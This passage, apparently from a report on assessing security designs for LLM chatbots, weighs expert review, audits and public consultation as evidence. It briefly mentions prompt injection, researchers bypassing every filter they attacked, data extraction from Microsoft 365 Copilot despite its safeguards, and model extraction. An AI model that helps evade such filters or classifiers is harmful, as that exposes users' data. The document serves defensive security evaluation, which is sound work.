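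This makes a reviewer's approval worth less than it seems. The group with no extra material accepted 9.1 of the real threats and 6.0 of the invented ones. If half the threats on a list are real, the share of accepted threats that are real is

9.1 / (9.1 + 6.0) = 60%.

So approval by one such reviewer raises the odds only from 50% to 60%. Reviewers who discuss each threat and know the system well may do better than freelancers working alone. The two practitioners who checked the 127 chatbot threats probably had both advantages. But a published statement that practitioners confirmed a list should include the number of threats they rejected, because a review that rejects none may not have tested the list well.

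Asking people to approve a list also does little to find what it leaves out. Mbaka and Tuma cite earlier experiments in which people applying STRIDE from scratch listed few incorrect threats but overlooked many valid ones.

Reviewers' opinions are an even less reliable guide to whether a safeguard works. *Threat-Based Analysis and Management of Security Risks in AI Chatbot Systems* (Oras, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Tartu, proposes defences against three attacks, including prompt injection. The main defence against prompt injection is to check every prompt before it reaches the model and to give the model strict instructions. Oras presented the work at a seminar and asked six people for their views. Five agreed that this defence would be effective and one was neutral. Oras concludes that the findings are valid because at least four of the six agreed with each threat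 and each defence.

In the same year, Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they attacked. Checking prompts sounds sensible and does stop some attacks, but nobody, including the six people at the seminar, can tell from a presentation how well a filter will withstand someone trying to get around it. Only one of the six had previously heard of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, yet four agreed that the proposed defence against it would work.

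Oras says that the group was small and that people with more expertise should repeat the check. More expertise would help determine which threats matter, but it might not help much in judging effectiveness, since specialists had built the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

Oras also tried a few attacks on ChatGPT for the thesis, which gives more direct evidence. In one, Oras repeatedly told the chatbot that the University of Tartu was in Finland, and ChatGPT looked up the answer and corrected the error. A few failed attempts by one person don't show whether the defence is strong or whether a more determined attacker would break it.

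### Whether an organisation can build the design

An audit can show whether an organisation has put guidance into practice. In a Swiss bachelor's thesis, *Securing a Customer-Facing AI*, Niederhauser (2026) audited a system for Electrosuisse, an industry organisation for electrical engineering. The title refers to a customer chatbot with document retrieval, but the abstract describes the system more generally as a live application that Electrosuisse had developed itself on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and mentions customer-facing services among future plans. The results may therefore apply more to the system around a chatbot than to the chatbot itself.

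Niederhauser assessed an application that had no record of its architecture and no earlier security assessment. He started with six ways somebody might misuse the application, turned them into requirements, and then derived 55 controls, each of which can be confirmed as present or absent with a single observation. "Protect the database" would be too vague, for example, whereas an auditor could check that "the database refuses connections from the public internet" by trying to connect. A script with read-only access to the settings collected the evidence, and Azure's own security assessment served as a second check.

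The thesis also sorts the controls into those that are automatic, those that are on by default, and those that exist only if a developer decides to build them. Every control that Azure supplies securely by default was in place, but almost every control that needed a decision was missing. The network was well designed, but most of the components that should have protected it were missing.

Niederhauser concludes that the developers had failed to make decisions more than they had made bad ones, so more advice would have changed little. The thesis instead supplies policies that make the cloud platform enforce about two-thirds of the controls automatically, including on future applications. It also contains a developer checklist and a reference architecture in which each component corresponds to a risk.

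This is good evidence about one organisation. The full thesis is confidential, so other researchers can't reuse the 55 controls or check how severe the gaps were. The claim that the framework will work unchanged for future Azure applications also needs to be tested on a second application.

Audits are also limited because a control can be present and still fail. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted sites, all of which would have passed a checklist audit, but Aim Labs still extracted data from it.

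Researchers who propose a reference architecture sometimes compare it with existing systems. *A Functional Software Reference Architecture for LLM-Integrated Systems* (2025) does this with open-source programs for computer vision, text processing and coding, looking at features such as whether each program uses several models and how it collects user feedback. A design that has a place for everything developers have built is probably realistic, but it isn't necessarily secure, since the existing programs may all lack the same safeguard.

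Building a design exposes problems that a comparison on paper can miss. CivicShield's layers, for instance, have to exchange permission tokens, risk scores, taint labels and alerts. Patil says an agency can buy the layers from different suppliers as long as these signals keep a common format, but leaves defining that format to future work. The benefits agency might find that one supplier's filter gives a risk score from 0 to 1 while another's monitoring software accepts only "low", "medium" or "high", so someone would have to decide which level a score of 0.6 belongs to. EPAM's three prototypes are more convincing on this point because the company had to make the parts work together, although it tested them only on small sets of cases.

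### Public consultation

Standards bodies and industry groups usually can't build everything they recommend, so they publish drafts and ask for comments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, accepted comments until 20 December 2025 on its draft of *Using Zero Trust to Secure Enterprise Information in LLM Environments*, a guide to keeping company information safe when staff use language models. The draft covers limits on who can share which data, training and usage agreements for staff, and software that monitors outgoing information.

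The Cloud Security Alliance credits people as reviewers only for comments on matters such as content, clarity and accuracy, not for correcting punctuation. Reviewers may use AI to write comments but must refine the result with their own expertise. The guide's authors decide which suggestions to adopt.

A list of reviewers at the front of a guide shows that people read it and commented, but not that they agreed with the final version or that their comments changed anything. A published table of comments and responses is more informative. For example, if a benefits agency commented that the advice on scanning letters didn't cover emails with a forwarded message inside, and the next draft added a rule for text with several authors, the table would be evidence that reviewers had found a missing threat. If the publisher rejected the comment, the reason would also be useful.

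Respondents are self-selected. A company that sells monitoring software has a strong reason to comment on a section that recommends it, and can pay someone to do so. It may also know more about the subject than anyone else. Cisco's commercial interest in filters is easy to see because its name is on the design, but a similar interest is harder to spot in one of 80 comments on a neutral-looking document. A benefits office with two security staff probably won't respond at all, and claimants almost certainly won't. Publishers can partly correct for this by stating each reviewer's employer and inviting groups that would otherwise stay silent.

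ETSI's European standard grew out of earlier British and American guidance, and each stage gave more people a chance to object. But each stage also takes time, and chatbots are released in the meantime. America.gov, for example, opened before NIST had published a draft overlay for chatbots. Liao and colleagues call threats to generative AI a "moving target" and have built their method so that others can add to it.

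Guidance writers could put the principles through a slow consultation and keep the attack examples in a separate document that they update every few weeks. A list of attack phrases may be out of date before the comment period closes, but checking that the person asking is allowed to open a file was good advice decades before chatbots and will probably remain so.

### When expert review is worth having

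Despite these weaknesses, expert review is often the only check available to an agency. Before the agency builds the assistant, there is no system to attack. Afterwards, it can't let outsiders test attacks on real claimants' files, and a realistic copy may cost more than a small agency's whole security budget.

A design review could also have caught several of the failures in real systems. At McHire, a reviewer who went through the API and asked what checks access to each applicant's record might have noticed that nothing did. At Meta, a reviewer could have asked which part of the software compares the new email address with the one on file. Reviewers do not need skill at attacking language models to ask these questions, but they do need an accurate description of how the system works, which is why the insurer's interviews and data-flow diagrams were useful.

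Expert review gives stronger evidence about restrictions than about filters. If a rule allows the email tool to send only to the claimant's verified address, a competent reviewer can read the rule and work out what it permits. The reviewer might also notice that a rule allowing "any address on the file" would include the landlord's. Reviewers can still make mistakes about restrictions, as the overlooked pop-up windows in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode showed. But they can't read a classifier in the same way and predict which letters it will miss, so a filter needs testing even if every expert approves of it.

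The benefits agency could make its review more informative with little extra effort. It should ask reviewers to write down threats before they see the agency's list, because reading a list tends to steer people toward similar threats. It could then use Mbaka and Tuma's method and mix five invented threats into a list of 40. If the reviewers accept four of the five, the agency should give little weight to their approval of the others. It could also remove five threats that it knows are real and count how many the reviewers add back.

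The reviewers should include a caseworker, someone who handles the agency's incoming post, and someone who doesn't sell security products. For each safeguard they approve, they should say what result would change their minds. For example, a reviewer who trusts the letter scanner might say that one leak in 50 planted letters would be too many. If the agency can later pay for even two days of attack testing, it can use these answers to decide which 50 letters to write first.
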